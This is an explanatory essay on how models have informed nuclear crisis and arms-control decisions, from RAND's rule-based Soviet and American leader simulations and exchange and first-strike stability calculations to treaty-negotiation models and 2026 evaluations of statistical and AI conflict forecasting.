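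This way of measuring closeness can produce a very poor match. Suppose one stored situation matches the present except that someone has used a nuclear weapon, while another differs only in five minor details of naval deployment. The program picks the first because it has fewer differences, and displays instructions written for a nuclear war. Jones and colleagues had added a way to weight the items differently but had used it only experimentally. They acknowledged that the agents often needed considerable human intervention.

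By 1986 the centre had prototypes that relied on "if this condition holds, then do that" rules. Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986) explain in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* how such an agent reached a decision. It first assessed the situation, using rules that condensed many details into a few broad judgements, such as the progress of the war, the prospects and the risks. One Soviet rule applied when both sides were already using battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe. It set the risks to "high" if there was warning of further nuclear escalation and either the capability for a disarming strike was high or striking second in an intercontinental exchange would be much worse than striking first. The threshold for "much worse" was a 50 per cent change in the ratio of weapons.

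The agent then updated its assumptions about the opponent and projected what would happen if it continued on its present course. Next it chose a level of escalation, then its objectives, then a strategy. It used these choices to select a war plan from a list that analysts had written in advance, and set limits on the plan, such as which commanders could use nuclear weapons. It first tested the plan in a "look-ahead", a game within the game that used the agent's own assumptions about the opponent. If the plan failed, the agent tried other strategies, then other objectives and finally another level of escalation.

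The rules for choosing a level of escalation were tables that the computer could run directly. The example below is a simplified version of one for a Soviet leadership in a European war, after the first demonstrative use of nuclear weapons (a small strike intended to show resolve).

| Main theatre | Elsewhere | Prospects | Risks | First choice | If that fails the look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
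| Goals met | Any | Any | Any | End the war | None listed |
| Progress | Good | Good | Low | Stay at demonstrative use | General battlefield nuclear war |
| Progress | Marginal | Good | Marginal | Stay at demonstrative use | General battlefield nuclear war |

Even someone who has never written a program can read the table, see what this leadership would do, and object to it. The table shows, for instance, that raising the risk from low to marginal does not change the decision, and that this leadership would consider a much larger nuclear war if its more limited plans failed, even though its army was advancing.

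### Why RAND built rival versions

RAND's analysts wrote several versions of each leadership, calling the Soviet ones Ivans and the American ones Sams. In the 1983 system, Ivan 1 was somewhat adventurous and contemptuous of the United States, while Ivan 2 was opportunistic but more careful. Jones and colleagues thought Ivan 2 might be close to a best estimate and Ivan 1 was a plausible bad case.

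Analysts used rival versions mainly because nobody knew which was right. Designers of other rule-based programs at the time could interview experts, such as doctors, whose judgement had been tested on many real cases. Davis and colleagues point out that superpower war had no such experts, because there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars. Their own reviewers disagreed about Ivan K, a later version representing a Soviet leader who disliked nuclear war but would fight one he thought inevitable. One reviewer called it "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any real Soviet leader, while others found it very realistic. With several versions, analysts could look for an American strategy that worked tolerably well against all of them.

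Rival versions also let the simulation include misjudgement. Each agent looked ahead using its own picture of the opponent, which could be wrong. Ivan 1, for example, might invade a country because he expected to face the more hesitant Sam 2, and then find himself at war with Sam 1. Ivan K could also revise his picture during the war. If he had assumed an American leadership that would not escalate and then received warning of nuclear use in Europe, a rule switched him to assuming that NATO would follow its declared policy up to an all-out strike. Warning of anything worse switched him to assuming the most dangerous American leadership on his list.

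But to keep the number of rules manageable, the designers had limited all the Ivans in the prototypes to wars that begin with a Soviet invasion of Iran or its neighbours. This excluded a crisis in which a frightened Soviet government misreads a NATO exercise, although the Board later concluded that something like this had happened in 1983. The designers knew such a mistake was possible, because their list of typical errors by leaders includes exaggerating the danger of a first strike because of surprise attacks in past wars. An analyst could have written an Ivan that made this error, but would also have had to add the kind of crisis in which it mattered.

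### Claims and validation

Davis and colleagues judged the prototypes highly successful. They believed that programming technique no longer limited progress, which now depended on better research into how nations behave. They thought the agents could help to evaluate forces and strategies, advise human players and make arguments about deterrence more rigorous. For example, an analyst who has to write down exactly when a Soviet leader would use nuclear weapons may discover that they and a colleague disagree because they have different circumstances in mind.

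The designers wrote that there was no way, even in principle, to validate the models' predictions of national decisions. As of April 1986, nobody had used the models in an applied study or scrutinized them thoroughly. The designers therefore proposed four other tests: whether the models usually performed as well as experienced human teams in war games, whether they considered the factors that former policymakers thought important, whether their style of decision was realistic, and whether working with them improved an analyst's reasoning. The designers claimed success on the last three, based on small discussion games and their own observations, and described these conclusions as "unabashedly subjective".

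All these tests rely on specialists, who may all make the same mistake. The designers also excluded peacetime decisions, the domestic pressures on leaders, and every crisis since 1945 except the one over Cuba, because they wanted to compare forces and strategies in a major war. This removed nearly all the real cases that could have shown a model to be wrong. The agents were therefore suited to exploring how a war might develop, but they provided no tested basis for predicting what a Soviet government would do. Any recommendation also depended on values the rule-writer had chosen.

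### What explicit rules make visible

An analyst who distrusted one of Ivan K's decisions could find the rule responsible, change its threshold from 50 per cent to 30, and run the game again from the same point. If the decision changed, the analyst knew that it depended on that threshold. This was practical because each prototype had only about 4,000 lines of code, written in a language that RAND had designed for people with little experience of computers. Davis and colleagues warned that a large collection of rules can be as hard to understand as ordinary computer code, and VRYAN, with its 40,000 weighted elements, was probably even harder to understand.

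Analysts cannot inspect a language model this way. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training, and no single line contains its assumption about when a Russian president would use a nuclear weapon. A user can ask it to explain an answer, but the explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe what produced the answer. Researchers can change the prompt and see whether the answer changes, but this reveals only some of what the model responds to, not a complete list of its assumptions.

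A language model can respond to situations that nobody has written rules for. RAND's agents could only choose from prepared war plans, because the AI of the time was far from able to invent a sensible strategy from scratch. For an official who wants to explore possibilities, that flexibility may justify using a model whose assumptions are harder to inspect. This drawback is harder to accept when the official wants a prediction or a recommendation, because they need to know what it assumes about the other side.

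People can inspect an assumption and still accept it. VRYAN's central premise, that a superior United States might attack, was easy to state, and the KGB officers at headquarters knew it and agreed with it.

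## Mathematical models used in arms-control and other treaty talks

VRYAN and RAND's automated leaders both depended on assumptions about what a government would decide. Treaty negotiators have had more success with models that only calculate the consequences of a decision, while people make the decision itself. For example, a delegation can use such a model to estimate how many missiles would survive an attack, but can't use it to predict whether an attack will happen.

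### How a nuclear exchange model works

A nuclear exchange model estimates what each side would have left after one of them attacked the other's weapons. The main inputs are the number of targets, the number of warheads fired at each, and the kill probability, which is the chance that one warhead destroys its target. Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each missile silo, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its silo. A silo survives only if both warheads fail. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the attacker can expect to destroy 96 per cent of the silos.

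How much this achieves depends on how many warheads each missile carries. An attacker needs 200 warheads to destroy about 960 warheads on 100 missiles that carry ten each, but 2,000 to destroy the same number on 1,000 missiles that carry one each. The table shows what happens if both sides have the same force of 1,000 land-based warheads.

| Force on each side | Warheads fired at each silo | Attacker has left | Victim has left |
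|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles, ten warheads each | 2 | 800 | 40 |
| 1,000 missiles, one warhead each | 1 | 0 | 200 |

Leaders who fear an attack have a strong reason to fire first when each missile carries ten warheads, but when each carries only one, the attacker uses up its whole land force and still faces 200 warheads.

The calculation assumes that the two warheads fail independently. If the same guidance error made both miss, the second would add nothing, and the attack on the ten-warhead missiles would destroy about 800 warheads instead of 960. The calculation also assumes that the victim's missiles are still in their silos when the attack arrives.

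People who disagree about such a model can at least find out where they disagree. In the RAND memoir *Thinking About America's Defense*, Glenn Kent (2008) describes a dispute from the 1960s, when he was an Air Force officer working on nuclear strategy. (He is not the Sherman Kent of the Cuba estimate.) Another general wanted the United States to plan on two warheads for every Soviet silo, and insisted on a kill probability (*p*) of 0.9 where Glenn Kent had used 0.6. The second warhead matters only if the first fails, so it adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the chance of success. That is 0.24 if *p* is 0.6 but only 0.09 if *p* is 0.9, so the general's higher figure weakened his case for a second warhead. By Kent's account, Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, opened the meeting by announcing that he meant to demote Glenn Kent, but left the room after seeing the flaw in the general's argument.

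### START II and the ban on multiple warheads

In January 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which banned land-based intercontinental missiles with more than one warhead. In his letter in the U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), President George H. W. Bush called these missiles the most destabilizing type of nuclear weapon. The treaty let each country keep up to 1,750 warheads on submarine-launched missiles, each of which could still carry several. The exchange model supports this exception, because an attacker who can't find a submarine can't trade one warhead for many. Bush didn't cite a calculation, so his letter shows that the treaty followed the same logic as the model, but not that a model persuaded anyone.

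The benefit of the ban also depends on the size of the forces. In *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, found that stability increases as the number of warheads per missile falls, but that single-warhead and three-warhead missiles are about equally stable when there are few of them.

START II never took effect. *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II (1993)* records that Russia withdrew on 14 June 2002 because the United States had left the treaty limiting missile defences. The withdrawal did not change the arithmetic of attacking silos, which matters again now that New START has expired. If either country adds warheads to its silo-based missiles, each silo becomes a more attractive target.

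### Testing a proposed limit

Negotiators can also use an exchange model to check whether a limit would work as intended. In the early 1960s two professors working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed that each superpower keep its mobile missiles inside a small area, 50 by 50 kilometres, which would have made inspection easier. Glenn Kent, then a fellow at Harvard, assumed that each side wanted 300 missiles to survive a first strike and that each attacking missile would destroy everything within 3.5 square kilometres. If the enemy fires *N* missiles into an area of *S* square kilometres, the fraction of mobile missiles that survives is e^(−3.5*N*/*S*).

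If the enemy attacked with 800 missiles, about a third of a country's own missiles would survive, so it would need 919 to be sure of keeping 300. But if it deployed 919, the enemy would need more than 919, and so on. Within that area, no equal number of missiles could satisfy both sides, so the treaty would have given each a reason to keep building.

The formula also shows how much larger the area would have to be. If both sides have *N* missiles, each can count on *N*e^(−3.5*N*/*S*) survivors, which is at most *S*/(3.5e), where e is about 2.718. For 2,500 square kilometres that maximum is 263, which is too few. For 3,000 it is 315, and Kent found that equal forces of between about 600 and 1,200 missiles would then satisfy both sides. The minimum area is about 2,850 square kilometres, or a square with sides of a little over 53 kilometres. Few delegates would have guessed that adding three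 or four kilometres to each side could be enough. The exact figure is not very reliable, though, because a warhead with a 10 per cent larger lethal area would raise the minimum by 10 per cent.

Kent then proposed limiting the total volume of each side's missiles, which a government could estimate from their length and width. The negotiators of the 1970s counted missiles instead. A Soviet SS-18, which could lift about 8,000 kilograms, therefore counted the same as an American Minuteman III, which could lift about 1,000. In 1983 President Reagan endorsed a later version of Kent's idea, but the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks over new American missiles in Europe. As far as Kent knew, no treaty adopted the idea.

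### The first-strike stability index

In RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Glenn Kent and his colleague David Thaler published an index that condenses such calculations into one number. The analyst runs the exchange model twice for each country, once with that country striking first and once with it striking second. The analyst then converts the weapons each side has left into damage to the other side's "value", which includes its people, industry and leadership. American value was more concentrated, so 2,000 weapons could damage about 80 per cent of it but only 55 per cent of the Soviet Union's.

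The cost of a war to one side is then

C = D(own) + λ × [1 − D(other)]

where D(own) is the share of its own value that it loses, D(other) is the share of the other side's value that it destroys, and λ is the weight it gives to damage it fails to inflict. Kent set λ at 0.3. If both sides lose 70 per cent, the cost to each is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79. The index combines four such costs:

Index = [C(first) / C(second)] for the United States × [C(first) / C(second)] for the Soviet Union

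The index is 1 if neither side can reduce its costs by striking first, and 0 if either side can strike first at no cost to itself.

In an invented example, the side that strikes first loses 70 per cent of its value and the side that strikes second loses 80 per cent. The cost of striking first is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the cost of striking second is 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.89. The ratio is 0.85 for each side, so the index is about 0.73. If the side that strikes first loses only 20 per cent and the side that strikes second loses 90 per cent, the costs are 0.23 and 1.14, the ratio is 0.20 and the index is 0.04.

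In the memoir, Kent reasons that a leader who waits faces the cost of going second multiplied by the probability of being attacked. Striking first therefore has the lower cost only if that probability is higher than C(first)/C(second), which is 85 per cent in the stable example and 20 per cent in the unstable one. The forces determine this threshold, but the index does not estimate how likely each leader thinks an attack is, which American analysts were trying to judge in 1983.

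The index also assumes that leaders on both sides know these costs, give the same weight to damage they fail to inflict, and choose whatever costs less. The weight, λ, has little effect in the stable example, where changing it from 0 to 1 moves the threshold only from about 0.88 to 0.82. The assumption that leaders calculate at all is more doubtful. Paul Davis, who helped design RAND's automated leaders, examined first strikes that come from desperation and fatalism in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989). Kent accepted that stress and bad information could cause a war, but did not think anyone could quantify them. He used the index to compare one set of forces with another, not to measure how safe the world was.

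Several results went against common opinion. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found that cutting the number of weapons could make a first strike more tempting, because the types of weapon and how each side bases them matter more than the total. For example, a treaty that cut the number of submarines without keeping a larger share of the remaining ones at sea would leave fewer weapons out of the enemy's reach. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defences generally reduce stability, partly because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. The RAND group also found, but decided not to emphasize, that some cheating on treaties would be stabilizing, since an enemy can't destroy missiles whose location it doesn't know.

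They did recommend that leaders come to see putting nuclear forces on alert early in a crisis as stabilizing. This is correct by the index's measure, because bombers ready to take off and submarines at sea are harder to destroy. But it would have been dangerous advice for Perroots in November 1983, when Soviet analysts were watching for such an alert. An alert raises the threshold for striking first, but it may also raise the other side's estimate of the chance of an attack, and the index includes only the first effect.

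### Seabed mining and the Law of the Sea

In the 1970s, governments negotiating a treaty on the law of the sea had to decide what companies should pay to mine metal-rich nodules on the international seabed. Nobody had yet mined the nodules commercially, so there were no profits to examine. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by J. D. Nyhart built a model of a project that would collect three million tons of nodules a year. Doelling (1978) describes the model in *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining*. If a user entered a new mine depth, the program recalculated the pumping power, the best pipe size and the cost of both. The model had almost 200 inputs, each with a published starting value, and users could change nearly all of them.

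With the model's starting values, a company would spend about $560 million before it earned anything, and the project would return 18 per cent a year. Mining companies, banks and government agencies reviewed drafts, but MIT's researchers had worked out more than three-quarters of the cost estimates independently of the four main mining consortia. That independence mattered because delegates from poorer countries had little reason to trust the industry's figures.

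The negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* made one dispute from the talks famous. According to *Law of the Sea Conference*, in LitCharts' guide to the book, India wanted companies to pay a large fee before they began mining, and the United States wanted no such fee. Doelling's figures show how a model could help. The project was worth $145 million in today's money at a discount rate of 12 per cent, and $36 million at 16 per cent. If each company had to pay $60 million on the first day, then, ignoring tax, the project would still be worth $85 million to a company satisfied with 12 per cent, but a company that required 16 per cent would lose $24 million. Supporters of a large fee could see from this that it might drive companies away, and opponents that the project might be able to bear some fee.

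Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, looked at four negotiations that used models. He argued that if a model appears independent and credible, delegates can use it to learn about the problem, find deals that benefit both sides, and change position without "conceding" to their opponents. However, a model may be irrelevant if the parties' basic values clash. The Law of the Sea talks illustrate both points. Delegates reached a detailed agreement on mining finance, but the United States then rejected the results (Sebenius, 1984, *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*).

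After the agreement, the International Seabed Authority, which the treaty created, discussed payments again with the help of a newer MIT model (International Seabed Authority, 2022). MIT's researchers had compared several rival models, but they didn't have the Chinese one, so they relied on a presentation, a completed data form and answers to their questions (International Seabed Authority, 2022). The newer MIT model was open enough for the marine scientist Andrew Thaler to question its manganese prices in *Updated financial model for deep-sea mining makes more sense, fewer dollars* (Thaler, 2024). Governments were still negotiating the mining rules in March 2026 (Berman, Owley and Broad, 2026).

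### Acid rain and the 1994 sulphur protocol

The European acid-rain talks went further by basing a treaty on a model's results. In 1985 governments had agreed, without using an integrated model, to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent each. For the next agreement, they planned a uniform cut of 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre in Austria funded by both East and West, had built a model called RAINS. It combined calculations of how much pollution each country emits and what it would cost to reduce it, where the wind carries it, and how much harm it does there (Hordijk and Amann, 2007, *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*).

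Uniform cuts are wasteful because a ton of sulphur does more harm in some places than in others. Unlike granite soils, for example, limestone soils can neutralize acid. Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 tons, and a sensitive forest receives half of A's sulphur and a tenth of B's, or 60 tons. The forest can tolerate 30. If both countries halve their emissions, they remove 100 tons and the forest gets 30. If only A acts, it can get the same result by removing 60 tons. The second plan is cheaper overall if each ton costs the same to remove, but A pays more than under the first plan and B pays nothing. The model can find the cheaper plan, but it can't determine whether B should help pay for it.

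In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. In one, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than they could tolerate fell from 30 per cent in 1990 to 7 per cent. With minor changes, this scenario became the basis of the protocol that 33 governments signed in Oslo in 1994. Hordijk and Amann estimate that it saved several billion euros a year compared with uniform cuts. Both had led the work on RAINS, so they are not neutral judges of its influence. In a chart, they also attribute part of the reduction in sulphur since 1960 to changes in Europe's energy sources.

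They give several reasons for the delegates' trust. The researchers came from many countries, so nobody could dismiss RAINS as a Swedish or Russian model. IIASA reviewed the input data with individual governments, made the information available and trained officials to run their own scenarios. Much of the input also described things a sceptical government could measure for itself, such as the acidity of its soils.

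### Would the same conditions hold for a model of intentions?

A government has good reasons not to publish a model of how its adversary makes decisions. If the published model treated submarines leaving port as the main sign of an attack, the adversary could keep them in port before a real attack, or send them out as a bluff. Governments had reasons to deceive IIASA too, for example by exaggerating the cost of cleaning up their power stations, but the soil chemistry it studied did not change in response to being modelled.

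Joint review would be even harder. If American and Russian officials had to check an estimate of how much damage Russia's president would accept before backing down, the Russians would know most about it, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate, because deterrence depends on looking determined. Even the president might not know the answer. Inspectors can check weapons far more easily. Under START II, Russia could keep 90 of its SS-18 silos for smaller missiles if it poured five metres of concrete into the bottom of each and fitted a ring too narrow for an SS-18 at the top. Inspectors could have measured the concrete and the ring, but they have no comparable way to check a promise or a threat.

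The inputs to a model of intentions often have no unit of measurement. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American research institute, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to simulate a conflict with China under different nuclear postures. Each run randomized inputs such as alliance cohesion, regime stability and "risk appetite". Varying these inputs can help an analyst explore what might happen, but nobody can measure a government's risk appetite to find out which runs used the right value, however many runs there are.

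Models of consequences also depend partly on human behaviour. In the seabed model, a 25 per cent fall in revenue cut the annual return by about nine percentage points, and revenue depended on the price of nickel, which depends on what buyers do. But nickel is priced daily on the market, so people can soon see that a forecast was wrong. Users can often notice errors in the calculation as well. In Doelling's summary, the return falls when operating costs fall by a quarter and rises when they rise, which anyone who has run a business can see is the wrong way round. Errors in a model of crisis behaviour may be harder to notice, because a mistaken claim that Chinese leaders would back down after losing a base might look reasonable.

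A language model could help a delegation write or run a nuclear exchange model, because another analyst could check the code and repeat the calculation without the language model. Analysts have to check predictions of the other side's choices against past choices, and the longest records are of smaller clashes and wars.

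## Statistical forecasts of wars and crises

Researchers have records of armed clashes between states going back to 1816, so statistical forecasters can check their predictions against many real outcomes, which the designers of RAND's automated leaders could not do. Very few of those clashes involved two nuclear powers, so skill at forecasting ordinary conflicts may not carry over to nuclear crises.

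### Records of disputes, crises and deaths

The Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset contains more than 2,000 confrontations between states. *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes* (2007) defines such a dispute as one involving the explicit threat, display or use of military force. The dataset therefore includes both world wars and naval shows of force that end without fighting.

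Researchers at the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project record a crisis when leaders perceived a threat to basic values, a limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. They have found more than 470 since 1918. Their judgments about what leaders perceived can be controversial. For example, they include Able Archer, although historians disagree about how threatened Soviet leaders felt.

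Other datasets record single events. In 2007 the Pentagon's research agency began funding the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), whose software turned news stories into records of who did what to whom. Sean O'Brien, who managed the programme, explains in *Crisis Early Warning and Decision Support* (2010) that its models forecast five kinds of trouble, from rebellions to international crises. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths from armed conflict up to three years ahead, both for whole countries and for grid squares about 55 kilometres across.

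A typical model of disputes between states estimates the probability of fighting for every pair of states in every year. It uses past cases to estimate how much a shared border, an alliance, heavy trade or democracy on both sides raises or lowers that probability, then combines these effects. Models of violence inside countries rely more on recent deaths, population and poverty.

### How forecasters keep score

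Most forecasting contests use the Brier score or something close to it. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

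This score is hard to interpret when events are rare. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of states and 10 of them will fight this year. A forecaster who gives every pair 1 per cent is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.0099, but the forecasts don't show which pairs are more likely to fight. A second forecaster gives 40 per cent to 20 pairs, of which 8 fight, and 0.2 per cent to the other 980, of which 2 fight. These forecasts are far more useful and score 0.0068. Both scores look almost perfect compared with 0.25, the score for giving every pair 50 per cent. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a test of language models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, compares each model's score with the score for always forecasting the base rate.

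Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of conflict above a randomly chosen case of peace. It can also make a model look better than it is. The model in *Triangulating War* (2018) was trained on data from 1816 to 1990 and then forecast the fatal disputes of 1991 to 2001. It scored quite well, but the paper warns that peace is easy to predict when nearly every case is peaceful. Suppose a model catches 8 of our 10 fighting pairs and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the peaceful ones. It still issues about 50 false alarms, so only about one warning in seven is right.

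### Continuing wars and sudden ones

Past violence is the best predictor of future violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that uses no other data. Its forecasts over 36 months had an AUC of 0.93, and only the best combination of VIEWS models scored higher, by a small margin. But its average precision (roughly the share of warnings that prove correct, averaged over all warning thresholds) was only 0.27.

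A forecast that relies heavily on last year's deaths tends to spread its predicted deaths into surrounding areas. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid squares, but only 7 squares had that many. A rival model, which searches for similar past patterns in other places, predicted 8 such squares. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the paper's own method.

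At the country level, past conflict is a good guide to future conflict. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that 77 countries had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. Ukraine had the most deaths, at 57,166, followed by Israel and Palestine combined, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sudan. All of them were already at war before August 2024, so a forecast that repeated the previous year's list would have included them.

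The same method fails when two states at peace go to war. Fighting in eastern Ukraine killed few people in 2021, so a projection from those deaths would have given no warning of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) calls violent conflict between states "notoriously hard to predict" and found few models that attempted it. Forecasts of continuing violence can help a relief agency decide where to send food, but an arms-control official already knows that Ukraine is at war and needs warning of new wars.

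### AI forecasters in 2026

People can sometimes see such changes coming by reading the news and thinking about motives, and language models can now do this too. Human forecasters have a mixed record. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic specialists and found them barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better. The US government funded part of this research through a tournament that began in 2010. One team had more than 9,000 participants, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026).

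Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that scores forecasters on a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50 per cent to every question earns 50. Harford reports that superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. By his explanation of the scale, 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so its comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard the newer questions are.

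AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had previously won the contest, which is open to people and machines. While the contest was still running, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compared such results to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with one of the companies that enter the contest.

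In a stricter comparison, the FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus (the forecasting website behind the Cup) gives the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI "bots", which cannot see the professionals' answers. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer.

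Live tournaments also prevent models from answering from memory. A review of Metaculus's research, *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, cites an experiment in which researchers told models to answer as if they had no information about the outcome. Their Brier scores still differed by 52 per cent from those of models that actually had none. According to the same review, earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters are doubtful because most relied on questions that had already been settled.

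### How the AI systems did on geopolitics

Neither FutureEval report gives a separate score for geopolitics. The spring questions included geopolitics and nuclear risks among 17 categories, but Metaculus broke the results down only by answer format. On the 63 yes-or-no questions, the format closest to "will Russia comply?", the bots trailed by 2.5 points, a gap too small, on too few questions, to mean much. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes the questions behind Metaculus's comparisons as mostly geopolitical, but the two examples Metaculus calls typical concern Tesla's deliveries and a stock-market listing by OpenAI.

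Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, says ForecastBench has too few new geopolitical situations of the kind its clients ask about. Its *Not So Fast* complains that one question counted as an example of real-world judgement was whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company has an obvious interest in making this objection, but the objection is reasonable. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, forecasters say AI does well where data are plentiful but struggles with geopolitical questions where data are sparse.

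Studies of conflict alone point the same way, though some used old models. For example, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) gives a model 60 days of records on an ongoing war and asks whether the war will escalate, meaning that deaths in the next two weeks will exceed 130 per cent of the recent level. This happened in 21 per cent of 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, so a model that always answered no would be right 79 per cent of the time.

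*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) put 660 questions about whether conflicts would escalate to two models from 2024, in one condition without any evidence to read. In seven countries that get little coverage, Meta's Llama 3.3 answered yes all 210 times, but only 53 of the conflicts escalated. OpenAI's GPT-4o missed every escalation in four heavily covered countries. Today's best models would probably do better, particularly with news to read, but the pattern is still worrying because the kind of error depended on how much had been written about a country. In March 2026, *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* tested models on a conflict that began after their training ended. The models were more reliable about its knock-on effects than about what the two sides intended.

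This evidence suggests that the best AI systems now forecast ordinary political events about as well as top human forecasters do, but nobody has shown that they can do this for a new confrontation between governments.

Arms-control officials also need conditional forecasts. The official in the autumn of 2025 wanted to know how Russia would behave if the United States accepted Putin's offer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on unconditional ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems were improving but probably still trailed the top superforecasters.

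Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. In the invented example at the start, Russia complied with probability 0.8 if the United States accepted the offer and 0.5 if it refused. Suppose relations between the two countries are good half the time. When they are good, the United States accepts with probability 0.8 and Russia complies with probability 0.9. When they are bad, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. Russia's behaviour depends only on relations, not on the American answer. But acceptance is a sign of good relations, so Russia complies with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 when the United States accepts and 0.5 when it refuses, as in the original example. An official who read the difference as the effect of accepting would give up the freedom to add warheads without making Russia any more likely to comply.

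### Hidden resolve

Astral Codex Ten estimates, in what its author calls napkin maths, how much forecasters could improve. If a prediction market gave a 50 per cent chance to something that later happened, the best possible AI would have given it between 54 and 62 per cent. For crises between states, the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives a reason to expect a limit. Its argument starts from the losses that war causes on both sides. If two governments agreed on how a war would end, they could divide whatever was in dispute in the same proportions and avoid those losses.

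Suppose a territory is worth 100 units to countries A and B. In a war, A could expect to gain 60 of them, and each side would lose 10 to the fighting. A prefers any deal that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than 70. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both.

Now suppose that B can't tell whether the harm a war would do to A is 10 or 30. If it is 10, A will fight if offered less than 50, but if it is 30, A will settle for 30. B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is 10. By offering 50, B avoids war and keeps 50. By offering 30, B has a 70 per cent chance of keeping 70 and a 30 per cent chance of a war worth 40 − 10 = 30 to it, which averages 58. B therefore offers 30 and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. A could say that the harm would be only 10, but it would have reason to say so even if the harm were 30, so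 B has no reason to believe it.

An outside forecaster who knows only what B knows can't do better than 30 per cent here. If a forecaster had proof that A was tough, B could use that proof too and would offer 50, and there would be no war. Erik Gartzke concluded in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that whatever both sides can observe has already shaped their offers, so what tips them into war is largely what observers can't see. The argument is strongest where governments bargain carefully over public facts, and weaker where they blunder or where a war has causes that neither side bothers to hide. Fearon also allows for wars in which both sides know the facts but can't trust each other's promises, for example because striking first would bring a large advantage. A forecaster could estimate some of that danger from the weapons themselves, as the exchange models did.

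Forecasters have less of the information they need in a nuclear crisis. Carrying out a nuclear threat would be disastrous, so a leader who would never do it has a strong incentive to appear willing. Governments also hide military movements that might reveal their intentions. VIEWS uses news reports of deaths to update its forecasts every month, but American analysts learned the extent of the 1983 Soviet air alert only weeks later.

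The other side can also respond to a forecast. If Chinese officials learned that Washington expected them to back down after losing a base, they would have a reason to hit back harder, to correct that impression. Past crises can't show how large this effect is, because the leaders in them were not facing an opponent who relied on such forecasts.

### Twenty crises without nuclear use

Matthew Kroenig used the ICB list to find crises in which nuclear-armed states faced each other. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) counts 20 between 1945 and 2001, from the Korean War to the confrontation that followed an attack on India's parliament. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of them. If the crises were independent and each carried the same risk *r* of nuclear use, the chance of no nuclear use in all 20 is (1 − *r*)²⁰.

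| Risk of nuclear use per crisis | Chance of 20 crises without it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 14% | 5% |

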